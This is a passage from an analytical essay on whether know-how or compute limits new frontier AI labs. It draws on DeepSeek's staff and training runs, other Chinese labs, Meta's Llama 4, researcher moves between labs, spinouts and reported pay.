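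In the first study, 111 of the 201 authors with known affiliations (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. In the update, 145 of 271 had (53.5%), including ten of the core 31. Only 49 authors in the first study had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for a single year. The American institutions listed are mostly universities, with one author at Google and none at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

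DeepSeek seems to have had almost no staff who had learned to train frontier models at a leading American lab, and it was not a spinout of one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that local people made the V2 model, without returnees from overseas. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* quotes his answer to the claim that the best researchers are elsewhere: "maybe we can create such people ourselves".

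The exact percentages are uncertain. The American affiliations also include Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which suggests that OpenAlex has confused some authors with other people of the same name. Such mistakes inflate the share of people with experience abroad. OpenAlex also misses anyone who studied or worked abroad without publishing there, which lowers the share, and nobody has checked which error is larger.

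Namesakes are a bigger problem for the study's other main claim, that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had reported. Zegart and Johnston base this on citations. The median DeepSeek author had 249 and the median member of the core team had 501, compared with 338 for authors on OpenAI's o1 report. But the average DeepSeek author had 61 publications, which is a lot for somebody at the start of a career and may include papers by namesakes. By 2026 the median for all DeepSeek authors had risen to 681 citations, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's papers.

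Other evidence suggests that Chinese labs rely on young people. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), written after a group visit to several labs, describes doctoral students in their mid-twenties who do much of the work. Their internships last one or two years, and they get the same access to data and chips as full-time staff. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience for technical jobs, while American labs asked for 5.5. The Chinese average counts campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that gave a figure, it was 3.4 years, which is still clearly lower.

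These findings are evidence against the idea that frontier training needs a long apprenticeship. A student who joins a lab at 24 and contributes to a major model at 25 has learned the job much faster than the bomb designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed. But the student learns it from colleagues who have already trained several models, so this doesn't show that a company could start with students alone.

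### DeepSeek's chips and the $6 million figure

Much of the excitement about DeepSeek came from a claim that V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $6 million to train. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. Two thousand of these chips would need about 58 days. Renting them at roughly $2 per chip-hour would cost just under $6 million.

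DeepSeek said that this figure covered only the final run. It left out experiments, earlier models, salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. If total compute spending was ten times that of the final run, as it seems to have been at OpenAI in 2024, the total was about $60 million. Zegart and Johnston report that experts put it closer to half a billion. That estimate presumably includes buying hardware that DeepSeek went on using for other models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives a figure of $300,000 for R1, which covers even less because R1 started from the finished V3.

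High-Flyer had bought Nvidia chips for years to use in trading and research, and had a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before it founded DeepSeek. That was about a hundred times as many chips as EleutherAI had when it tried to copy GPT-3, and ten times as many as Meta's OPT team had. If each chip had run as fast as Meta's did, the cluster could have trained GPT-3 in under three days. High-Flyer's engineers also knew how to keep thousands of chips running before they trained a large language model.

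DeepSeek then worked its way up. The compute in this table comes from the standard formula.

| Model | Date | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | January 2024 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
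| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

No training run was much more than three times as large as the one before. The first model was well behind the frontier. DeepSeek was pleased that its chat version beat GPT-3.5, which was already more than a year old. By June 2024, a programming version of V2 was comparable to GPT-4 Turbo at code and mathematics, about seven months after OpenAI released that model. So roughly a year after its founding, DeepSeek was less than a year behind the leader, at least in those two areas.

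By V3, DeepSeek's team could complete a training run without once returning to an earlier saved state. Meta's engineers had to do that repeatedly when they trained OPT, in a run about a tenth the size. But V4, which used three times V3's compute, had sudden jumps in loss that DeepSeek's engineers could fix but not fully explain. Even a very skilled team had to learn new things when it trained a larger model.

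### What DeepSeek's success is evidence for

Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a brief based on the author study, treats DeepSeek as evidence that talent is crucial and that export controls and spending on compute can't fully protect America's lead. Talent mattered, but a study of one successful company's staff can't show how much, because it doesn't compare them with similar people who failed, perhaps with fewer chips.

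Compute only partly explains DeepSeek's success. In 2023 it had 10,000 chips, more than nearly every university and start-up, and without them its researchers could not have trained V3, however good their ideas. But many large companies had at least as many chips and produced nothing as good.

The remaining possibility is that DeepSeek's people have some rare ability. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, in which Nathan Lambert describes the same group visit in 2026, reports that rival labs think DeepSeek has the best research taste. They may well be right. But Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some of the Chinese labs with top benchmark scores started their foundation model effort only after DeepSeek, and that many Chinese companies took just six months to get roughly level with the best open models. A rare ability might explain why DeepSeek was first, but other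 labs can't have needed it to follow.

I think the case therefore supports a middle position.

A company with thousands of good chips and capable graduates can develop the know-how itself in a year or two, without hiring from leading labs. Once it publishes what it has learned, other teams can develop the know-how faster.

### V4 and the expansion of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4*, puts the model about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning, while CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, puts it about 8 months behind. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from all the test results.

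On a well-known set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4's overall rating was 800 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds on any given task. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a third estimate, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that on cybersecurity tasks V4 and a model from Zhipu performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. DeepSeek qualifies as frontier-capable on all three estimates.

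Part of the know-how behind DeepSeek's V4 came from competitors' publications. DeepSeek trained most of the model with Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot had made stable at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* also credits OpenAI for the method of capping extreme values that helped stop the jumps in loss.

The company has grown quickly since. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, puts its core team at about 150 in early 2025 and its total staff at more than 300 by the release of V4. V3's author list has 148 people under research and engineering, which fits the first figure. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.45 billion) in its first funding round and said it would at least double every department. In September it advertised about 150 more jobs, all for engineers with two to ten years' experience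 and none for researchers. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reports that the expansion was still under way in late October.

The September advertisements suggest that DeepSeek was short of people who could build and run large systems. Liang has said the company hires for ability rather than experience, but it wanted experienced people for this work. It was also planning a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips to run its models. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek had enough researchers, because the June drive included research posts and labs often recruit researchers privately.

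### Other small labs

Moonshot, which has a few hundred staff, is now at least as close to the frontier as DeepSeek. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked with researchers at Google and Meta. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 is much larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was the largest open-weight model available three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

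Assessments of K3 varied. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other interfaces, on a leaderboard run by the evaluator Arena. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives it 57 points on a broader index, where the top two American models scored 60 and 59. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who put the gap with the U.S. at "a matter of weeks".

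The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3's lag at four months or more, with six as his median guess. He thought that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and that Moonshot had trained it partly on other models' outputs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cybersecurity. The higher estimates of the lag seem more believable, because developers can prepare for public benchmarks more easily than for government tests, but even six months is well under a year.

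Moonshot also does original research. One of its methods, which lets each part of the network use the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, matched a standard model's performance with 20% less training compute. This gain is useful but far too small to make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

The other small labs had varied origins:

| Lab | Founders' background | Evidence about compute | Distance from the frontier |
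|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chinese hedge fund | V4-Pro's run took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 to 8 months (V4-Pro, April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Carnegie Mellon, with work at Google and Meta | No public total; K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters | Weeks to 6 months (K3, July 2026) |
| Zhipu | Tsinghua University | $216 million of research and development compute | About 4 months on narrow cybersecurity tests (GLM-5.2, 2026) |
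| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | 3,000 H200 chips for Mistral Large 3 in 2025 | Behind Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Ai2 | American non-profit | Largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters | Competitive only with open models of its size |

Two of the founders of Mistral, a French company, had worked on Meta's first Llama model, which is the kind of experience a spinout is supposed to need. Mistral still fell behind Chinese labs whose founders had less of it. Ai2 has plenty of know-how, which it publishes, but far less compute than the others. The table has too few labs to separate the effects of know-how and compute, but experience at a leading lab doesn't look like the main difference between the labs at the top and those at the bottom.

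Companies outside the AI industry have also trained models. Meituan, the food-delivery company, trained one with 560 billion parameters, and the electronics maker Xiaomi has released open-weight models. Lambert thinks these companies want to control a technology they expect to depend on, while their American equivalents would buy the service. If so, the shortage of such teams in the United States is weak evidence that American companies couldn't build them.

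However, the Chinese labs are not independent cases. Moonshot and DeepSeek have built on each other's published methods. Researchers move between the labs. Wu and colleagues found that 93% of job advertisements with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Five successes in such a close community are weaker evidence than five in different countries would be. A food-delivery company in Brazil could read the same papers, but it would have a harder time finding people who had worked on the last model.

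When Lambert asked the Chinese labs what was holding them back, they complained about a lack of Nvidia chips. That supports the view that compute is the limit for labs that already have the skill. But another member of Lambert's group warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were trying to make a good impression. A lab that wants to impress visitors is more likely to blame a shortage of chips than a shortage of talent.

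### Meta's Llama 4

Meta had ample compute, but it postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and did not release it in 2025. It had announced Behemoth that April, while the model was still in training, and released two much smaller ones, Scout and Maverick. Meta said that Behemoth used 288 billion parameters per token and was being trained on 32,000 chips, with more than 30 trillion tokens of data. If the model went through all of that data once, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and five times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out a year after Meta's announcement.

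The models Meta did release disappointed many developers. An experimental version of Maverick had placed second on Arena's chatbot leaderboard, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not release it. Maverick's own training run used 17 billion parameters per token and about 22 trillion tokens, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only two-thirds of what DeepSeek used for V3, so Maverick on its own isn't a good example of wasted compute. Behemoth is a better example, although Meta got some use out of it by training Maverick partly on its outputs.

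A lack of talented individuals is a poor explanation for Llama 4's weak reception, even though Meta responded by hiring researchers from its rivals at enormous expense. Meta had released Llama 3 the year before to a much better reception, so it clearly employed people who could train a large model. But Llama 4 was its first mixture of experts, so the engineers were doing something new, as the Livermore laboratory was when its first bomb tests failed. Some of the trouble may also have been technical bad luck.

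### Know-how that belongs to an organisation

Lambert blames the way Meta organised the work. Shortly before Llama 4 came out, he wrote in *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that Meta still seemed to be looking for a culture that would make the most of its talent and resources. In 2026 he reported heavy rumours that the Llama organisation had collapsed because of internal politics.

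His explanation starts with a lab's need to combine everyone's work into one model. Dozens of groups propose changes to the data, the architecture or the reinforcement learning. A change that helps in one group's experiments can hurt when combined with the others, so a few people have to choose among them, and good work often gets left out. These people depend on honest reports from whoever ran the experiments. If a director has promised a certain result, or a famous researcher insists on contributing to the final model, the choice stops depending on the evidence. Lambert has heard of labs paying off a top researcher to stop complaining that an idea had been left out.

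More staff can make this worse. A lab can easily add people to collect data or write evaluations, but Lambert thinks it can't easily add them to the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data. He recommends keeping that group small, preferably in one room, and splitting off only teams whose work doesn't interact with the rest. He also warns against training too many models at once, judging progress by a single benchmark, and overreacting when a run fails.

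This advice is explicit knowledge that a chief executive could read in ten minutes. Following it is harder, because senior people have to give up credit and control, and colleagues have to learn whose results they can trust. Another company can't acquire that trust by hiring a single employee or copying the code.

Google shows that an organisation can improve. It had excellent researchers and enormous compute, yet by Lambert's account it took longer than the other leading labs to get its organisation right, after several restructurings and muddled launches such as that of Bard, its first chatbot, in early 2023. By early 2025, Lambert counted Google among the labs with a healthy culture. Two years is a long time for a follower that has to stay within one year of the leader, and few companies could afford to keep spending for that long.

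Lambert's evidence is mostly private conversations, rumours and his own experience at Ai2, so outsiders can't check much of it. Bad management is also easy to find at a company after its model has failed. He thinks Chinese labs benefit from researchers with smaller egos and more patience for dull work. But a reader who said they worked at one of those labs replied that rivalry there was real, and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. The small size of the Chinese start-ups could explain their smoother cooperation just as well. DeepSeek may provide a test of this, since it is doubling its staff and will find it harder to keep everyone in one room.

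### Comparing the cases

| | Strong know-how | Weak know-how or poor organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ample compute | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now: at the frontier | Google around the launch of Bard; Meta with Llama 4: weaker models than their resources suggested |
| Limited compute | DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu: months behind; Ai2 and EleutherAI, with much less compute: further behind | Few documented cases |

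The right-hand column shows that ample compute doesn't guarantee a good model. The bottom-left cell shows that a skilled team can stay close behind the leaders with fewer chips, but it still needs enough of them, since Ai2 and EleutherAI were also skilled and didn't stay as close.

The table's evidence is partly circular, because outsiders judge a team's know-how mainly by its models. If Llama 4 had been excellent, they might have praised Meta's managers for bold leadership instead of calling the company badly organised. A fair test would rate each team's skill before its results came out. Lambert's doubts about Meta come closest to that, but they are one person's impression of one company.

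A more serious problem is that the cell for small teams that failed is empty, as it is in the leaderboard data, because small teams rarely write papers about failures and their investors have no reason to publicize the losses. Without a count of failures, the four successes could be four out of five attempts to follow DeepSeek, which would mean know-how is easy to acquire, or four out of fifty, in which case it may be very scarce.

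01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, is one of the few companies to have publicly given up training very large models. It had released well-regarded open models before it stopped in early 2025. Lee said that only the biggest companies could afford to continue. His explanation suggests that the limit was money and compute, but a founder would find it easier to tell investors that the chips cost too much than that the team wasn't good enough.

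## The market for researchers

The quickest way for the food-delivery firm to get know-how would be to hire people who already have it. These people can take their know-how to another frontier lab, to a spinout they found, or to an organisation that has no frontier-capable team yet. A move between frontier labs may change which of them is ahead, but only the other two routes can add to the number of frontier-capable teams.

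When a researcher leaves, the lab keeps much of what they know because their colleagues know it too. Hiring therefore spreads know-how as well as moving it, and how far it spreads depends on where researchers go.

### Moves between frontier labs

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and a leader of Google's Gemini models, announced he was joining OpenAI. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years. Shazeer now leads architecture research at OpenAI, according to *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. He had left Google before, in 2021, to found a start-up. Google got him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion technology-licensing deal, and he stayed for about two years.

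*Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, known for his work on AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in the same week. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has also joined Anthropic. Then on 5 August, Gemini's other two leaders, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left Google to start a company, according to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026).

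Google lost three leaders of its main AI project in seven weeks. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026), a Chinese article on star researchers who leave large companies, cites an Axios report that departures and low morale caused part of the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google still released Gemini 4 by December, and it is one of the strongest public models. Much of the work was presumably under way before the three left, so any damage may show up later. But Google has stayed at the frontier without them, which fits the idea that much of a lab's know-how belongs to the organisation.

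Researchers also often move between Chinese labs. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counts more than 100 moves in a year by senior AI staff at China's large internet companies and best-known start-ups. Nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, the ByteDance team that trains its main models, and nearly 30 of them joined a single Chinese company. Tech星球 doesn't name the company, but ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), an English summary, says it was Tencent. That is plausible, since the three people Tech星球 names as examples all went there. Allen, a headhunter, told Tech星球 that ByteDance's losses look large mainly because it employs so many people.

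DeepSeek has lost people too. *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) reports that Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent at the end of 2025 and that Guo Daya, a main author of the R1 paper, joined ByteDance in April 2026. According to 万, the author list of the V4 report has nearly 300 names and marks ten core researchers as having left. That suggests a loss of about 3%, though 万 compares the recruiters to people ransacking a house. DeepSeek still released V4 within a year of the frontier.

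Some of these moves concentrate know-how in fewer teams. When several Chinese start-ups gave up general-purpose models in 2025, many of their engineers took their experience to ByteDance and Tencent, which were still investing in such models.

### Spinouts

Anthropic is the best evidence that a spinout can become another frontier team. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and it now has the best public model. Other former OpenAI staff have since started several companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which investors have valued at more than $10 billion. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), valued at tens of billions of dollars. Jerry Tworek, a former research vice-president, founded Core Automation, with Nvidia as an early investor.

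These valuations reflect what investors expect rather than what the companies have built. Few people can have known more about training large models than Murati and Sutskever when they left. Yet the strongest public models at the end of 2026 still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so expert founders and a lot of money have not been enough to take the lead within about two years. A spinout might find it much easier to stay within a year of the leaders, if it chose to.

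华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* reports that Dean and Vinyals founded their company, Discovery Loop, with two other senior Google scientists, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, to automate scientific research. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is investing in it and will supply it with cloud computing. The founders could take their know-how with them but not Google's chips, and they will depend on their former employer for at least some of their compute. Discovery Loop may not become a frontier-capable team, since a company can automate research with models that somebody else trained.

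Most recent Chinese spinouts have chosen not to train general-purpose language models. Lin Junyang led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026. According to 万, investors valued his new company at $2 billion before it had a product or a public name. 万 says it will work on robots and models of the physical world, while Tech星球 describes it as an agent company. Tech星球 reports that people who left large companies during the first wave of Chinese start-ups wanted to train their own base models, but founders now prefer fields such as agents, robotics, drug discovery and programming tools.

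Lin and others like him know how to train a large model and can raise hundreds of millions of dollars, so a lack of know-how can't explain their choice. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has suggested a commercial explanation. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in China's *National Business Daily*, quotes him telling investors that too many Chinese companies train base models because they expect very high profits. He thought three or four competitors would be enough for a price war, and that many of the others would stop once they saw lower margins. Kemp made a similar point about states that could build centrifuges but chose not to.

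Allen estimates that only about ten companies in China can sustain spending on pretraining, well below the "dozens" of competitive developers that Gul counts. Allen also saw far fewer vacancies for work on general base models in 2026 than the year before.

### Moves to companies without a frontier team

Researchers who move to companies new to frontier AI could do the most to increase the number of capable teams, because those companies may already have money and chips. Luo Fuli, a major contributor to DeepSeek-V3, joined the electronics maker Xiaomi in November 2025 to run its MiMo lab. Ruan Chong left DeepSeek in January 2026 to become chief scientist of the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai (元戎启行). Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, left after nearly 20 years to join the heavy machinery maker Sany.

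Carmakers, drug companies and manufacturers now compete with AI labs for the same people. But somebody in the industry told Tech星球 that these employers care about whether a model works on a production line and reduces costs, not how it ranks on benchmarks. A carmaker can usually get that by adapting an open-weight model, so it has little reason to pay for a frontier training run. Most of these hires therefore spread the skill of using models, and Xiaomi is unusual in training its own large models.

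### Can a company buy know-how?

Meta made the most expensive attempt to buy know-how. In mid-2025, after the disappointing reception of Llama 4, it bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. It then hired researchers from its rivals. Meta already had plenty of compute, so its results are some evidence of what new people can add.

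In early April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the outcome of the hiring spree unknown. Meta released the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, later that month, about ten months after Wang's arrival. Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. The field becomes roughly three times as efficient each year, so by Meta's figures, its efficiency improved about three times as much as it would have if Meta had only kept pace. The new team looks better in this comparison because Maverick was a weak model. Meta also acknowledged that Muse Spark was behind its rivals in programming and long tasks.

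Meta's new researchers seem to have helped, but the company changed its managers and much of its software at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from the hires. Meta had also trained a well-regarded model, Llama 3, in 2024, so it was trying to recover, which is easier than starting from nothing.

Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, a month after the appointment of Luo, its star hire. The model uses 15 billion parameters per token and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three-quarters of what DeepSeek used for V3. Nobody can plan and carry out a run of that size in a month, so unless Luo was involved before her appointment became public, Xiaomi's existing team must have done most of the work. This suggests that a company outside the AI industry can build a capable team before it hires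 anyone famous, which is encouraging for the food-delivery firm.

Tencent had also trained a large model before its recruitment drive. Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, used 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens. That took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used for V3, which came out a month later. Tencent therefore had substantial compute and people who could finish a large run, yet 万 writes that it later admitted it had been slow in AI.

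At the end of 2025, Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. 万, citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that Tencent let him offer high salaries, stopped judging his team by leaderboards alone, and let the team keep its office when the rest of its division had to move to a remote one. In July 2026, more than half a year after hiring him, Tencent merged its language and multimodal departments and gave Yao control of both.

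By November two senior people were leaving Tencent. One was Pang Tianyu, the chief research scientist of the Hunyuan team, who had joined less than nine months earlier. The recruits from ByteDance may prove more valuable than any one star, because thirty people who have worked together can bring some of the shared habits that a single recruit has to leave behind. Tech星球 says they filled gaps in Tencent's training engineering and its infrastructure for visual models. The reports on Tencent's hiring describe people and pay in detail but not the resulting models, so they can't show whether the money was well spent.

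Meta, Xiaomi and Tencent each had chips and a working team before they made their best-known hires. Their experience suggests that hiring can strengthen a team within a year or so. A better test of whether hiring can create a team would be a company with 50,000 chips and no previous models that recruits 20 people from several labs. Spinouts are the closest real cases, but their founders choose each other and often have less compute.

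### What companies pay

Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, an investor's essay from mid-2025, argues that talent has become the bottleneck in AI because compute is more abundant. Its main evidence is pay. The table gives some reported figures, with yuan converted at about 6.75 to the dollar.

| Who | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Star researchers in the United States, 2025 | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions in extreme cases | Sequoia Capital |
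| Guo Daya, on moving to ByteDance | Rumoured to be nearly 100 million yuan in total ($15 million) | 万 |
| Core staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance's Seed | Often 10 million yuan a year or more ($1.5 million) | Tech星球 |
| Senior DeepSeek staff considering outside offers | At least 20 million yuan a year ($3 million) | Tech星球 |
| Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | About $350,000 a year | Epoch AI |
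| Junior researchers at DeepSeek | $100,000 to $200,000 a year | Epoch AI |

The largest figures are the least reliable. Some packages cover several years and consist mostly of shares, whose value can fall. Google's $2.7 billion deal for Shazeer's return also paid for a technology licence, so the sum wasn't his salary. Several of the Chinese figures come from Allen, a headhunter with a commercial interest in making the market seem competitive.

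Still, pay in China has risen fast. Allen recalls placing somebody in a core job for 4 million yuan a year, which was high at the time. At the end of 2025, a large company began offering core staff at leading labs three times their pay because it wanted to improve its models quickly. One start-up responded by raising its own key people's pay to around 10 million yuan.

Employers have also become pickier. In the early boom, Allen says, a mediocre candidate could get an offer. Companies now want people who went to a top university, joined a leading AI team straight afterwards, worked on a project from start to finish, and have three to five years' experience. Employers are paying extra for practical experience, as they would if much of the know-how were tacit. But three to five years is not long, and a new team could wait for more people to gain that experience.

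### Why high pay doesn't prove a shortage of talent

A researcher can earn a fortune even if compute is the limiting factor, because good judgement is worth more to a lab with a larger compute budget. If a researcher made a lab's compute 1% more productive, the improvement would be worth about $500 million to OpenAI, which committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The same improvement would be worth about $2 million to Z.ai, which spent $216 million on research and development compute.

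The formula that Whitfill and Wu used for research effort leads to the same conclusion. In that formula, the value of one more researcher is proportional to (effort ÷ labour)^(1/σ), where σ measures how easily compute and people can replace each other. The value of one more chip is proportional to (effort ÷ compute)^(1/σ). Take again the lab that multiplies its compute by ten and hires nobody:

| σ | Research effort | Value of one more researcher | Value of one more chip |
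|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy to substitute) | 4.6 times as much | 1.8 times as much | 0.74 times as much |
| 0.5 (hard to substitute) | 1.8 times as much | 3.3 times as much | 0.03 times as much |

Researchers become more valuable whether know-how or compute is the limit, so rising pay doesn't show which one is. Labs' demand for chips is better evidence. If talent were the binding constraint, extra chips would be almost worthless and labs would have little reason to buy them. Yet OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in a year, and Liang has said that DeepSeek buys as many chips as it can get at a reasonable price. This is evidence against Sequoia's claim that talent has replaced compute as the bottleneck, though it isn't conclusive, because labs also use chips to serve customers.

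The gap in junior pay is also consistent with the compute explanation. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. A new graduate in San Francisco is unlikely to be twice as capable as one in Hangzhou, but has many more chips to work with. Compute explains only part of the gap, however, because American technology companies also pay more in general.

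According to 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a record of a May 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that researchers' pay is a very small share of spending, even at American labs that offer $100 million, and that most of the money goes on compute. He also said that chips were so hard to buy that his purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) that year.

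DeepSeek had a little over 300 staff in the spring of 2026. If 50 of them earned 10 million yuan each and the other 250 earned 1.4 million, the top of Epoch AI's range for junior staff, the annual payroll would be 850 million yuan, or about 4% of the 20 billion yuan chip purchase. But Liang said that DeepSeek writes off a server over three to five years. Spread over four years, the purchase costs 5 billion yuan a year, and the payroll is 17% of that. If DeepSeek could buy only half as many chips, the share would double. So people are a minor expense at DeepSeek, though perhaps not quite as minor as Liang suggested.

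A small payroll shows that a company able to afford the chips can also afford the staff, at least at Chinese salaries. It doesn't show that talent is plentiful, as Cottier pointed out about GPT-3 projects, so a company may still fail to find the people it needs for reasons other than money.

Sequoia's essay gives another reason to doubt that talent will keep the number of teams small. According to the essay, AI researchers have short contracts that they can easily leave, so "anyone can be poached at any time". A lab therefore can't keep know-how to itself for long. Fierce bidding for researchers is a sign that rich companies are competing to lead, but it may also spread the skills that a follower needs.

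### Liang Wenfeng on chips and people

Liang has given apparently different answers about what holds DeepSeek back. When the Chinese publication Waves asked him in July 2024 whether he planned to raise money, he replied that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to ChinaTalk's annotated translation, *Deepseek*. In May 2026 he told investors that the company's greatest risk was losing the stability of its team.

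The 2024 remark comes from a published interview and the 2026 one from a leak. elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), published on 22 July, gives 52 remarks that the outlet collected from several sources. A longer transcript was circulating online at about the same time. 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) reproduces it but warns that speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI tool then edited it, and names and numbers may be wrong. The best support comes from 李 and 温, who report that one of DeepSeek's investors confirmed the transcript as genuine, though DeepSeek did not reply to their questions. The remark about stability appears in several versions with almost the same wording, so it is probably accurate, but the figures from the meeting are less certain.

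Liang doesn't seem to have changed his mind between the two remarks. According to 腾讯科技, he also told the investors that the bottleneck was resources, above all compute, rather than talent. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He guessed that the world's largest model used about 800 billion parameters per token, 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training a model that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei chips, not counting those needed for research. DeepSeek couldn't have afforded that even with all the money it was raising.

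Liang argued that other shortages might delay DeepSeek by six months or a year, but that with a stable team it would certainly reach its goal. Chips limited what DeepSeek could do next, even though his greatest fear was losing the team it already had. In 2024 he had likewise called the team, with its accumulated know-how and its culture, the company's moat.

He had reasons to stress both points to investors. The shortage of chips justified raising 50 billion yuan, and the risk to the team justified giving staff generous share options. But his later remarks are consistent with the 2024 interview, which he gave when he wasn't asking anyone for money.

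In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. He attributed a factor of two to weaker architectures and training methods, and another factor of two to learning less from their data. By 2026 he attributed even the difference in talent to compute, since researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so learn less. If he is right, some of what looks like a shortage of know-how is the result of an earlier shortage of chips, and a company that buys enough chips will gradually train its own experts.

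When an investor asked who could reproduce DeepSeek's published work, Liang said that every company was short of AI talent but that the shortage was temporary and had already eased a lot. He argued that new industries usually train large numbers of people within two or three years, as happened with web developers. Top salaries have risen since then, but according to Allen, only the best candidates get them. The general shortage could therefore have eased while competition for a few hundred people got worse.

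### What slows people down

Share options seem to work well for keeping researchers. 冯 lists four known researchers who left DeepSeek between November 2025 and April 2026, before it had raised outside money. After its first funding round, DeepSeek gave large option grants to its important and longest-serving staff, and reports of departures almost stopped. DeepSeek is now worth more than 500 billion yuan (about $74 billion) and has only a few hundred employees. It hopes to list its shares as early as 2027, so anyone who leaves before then may give up a lot of money.

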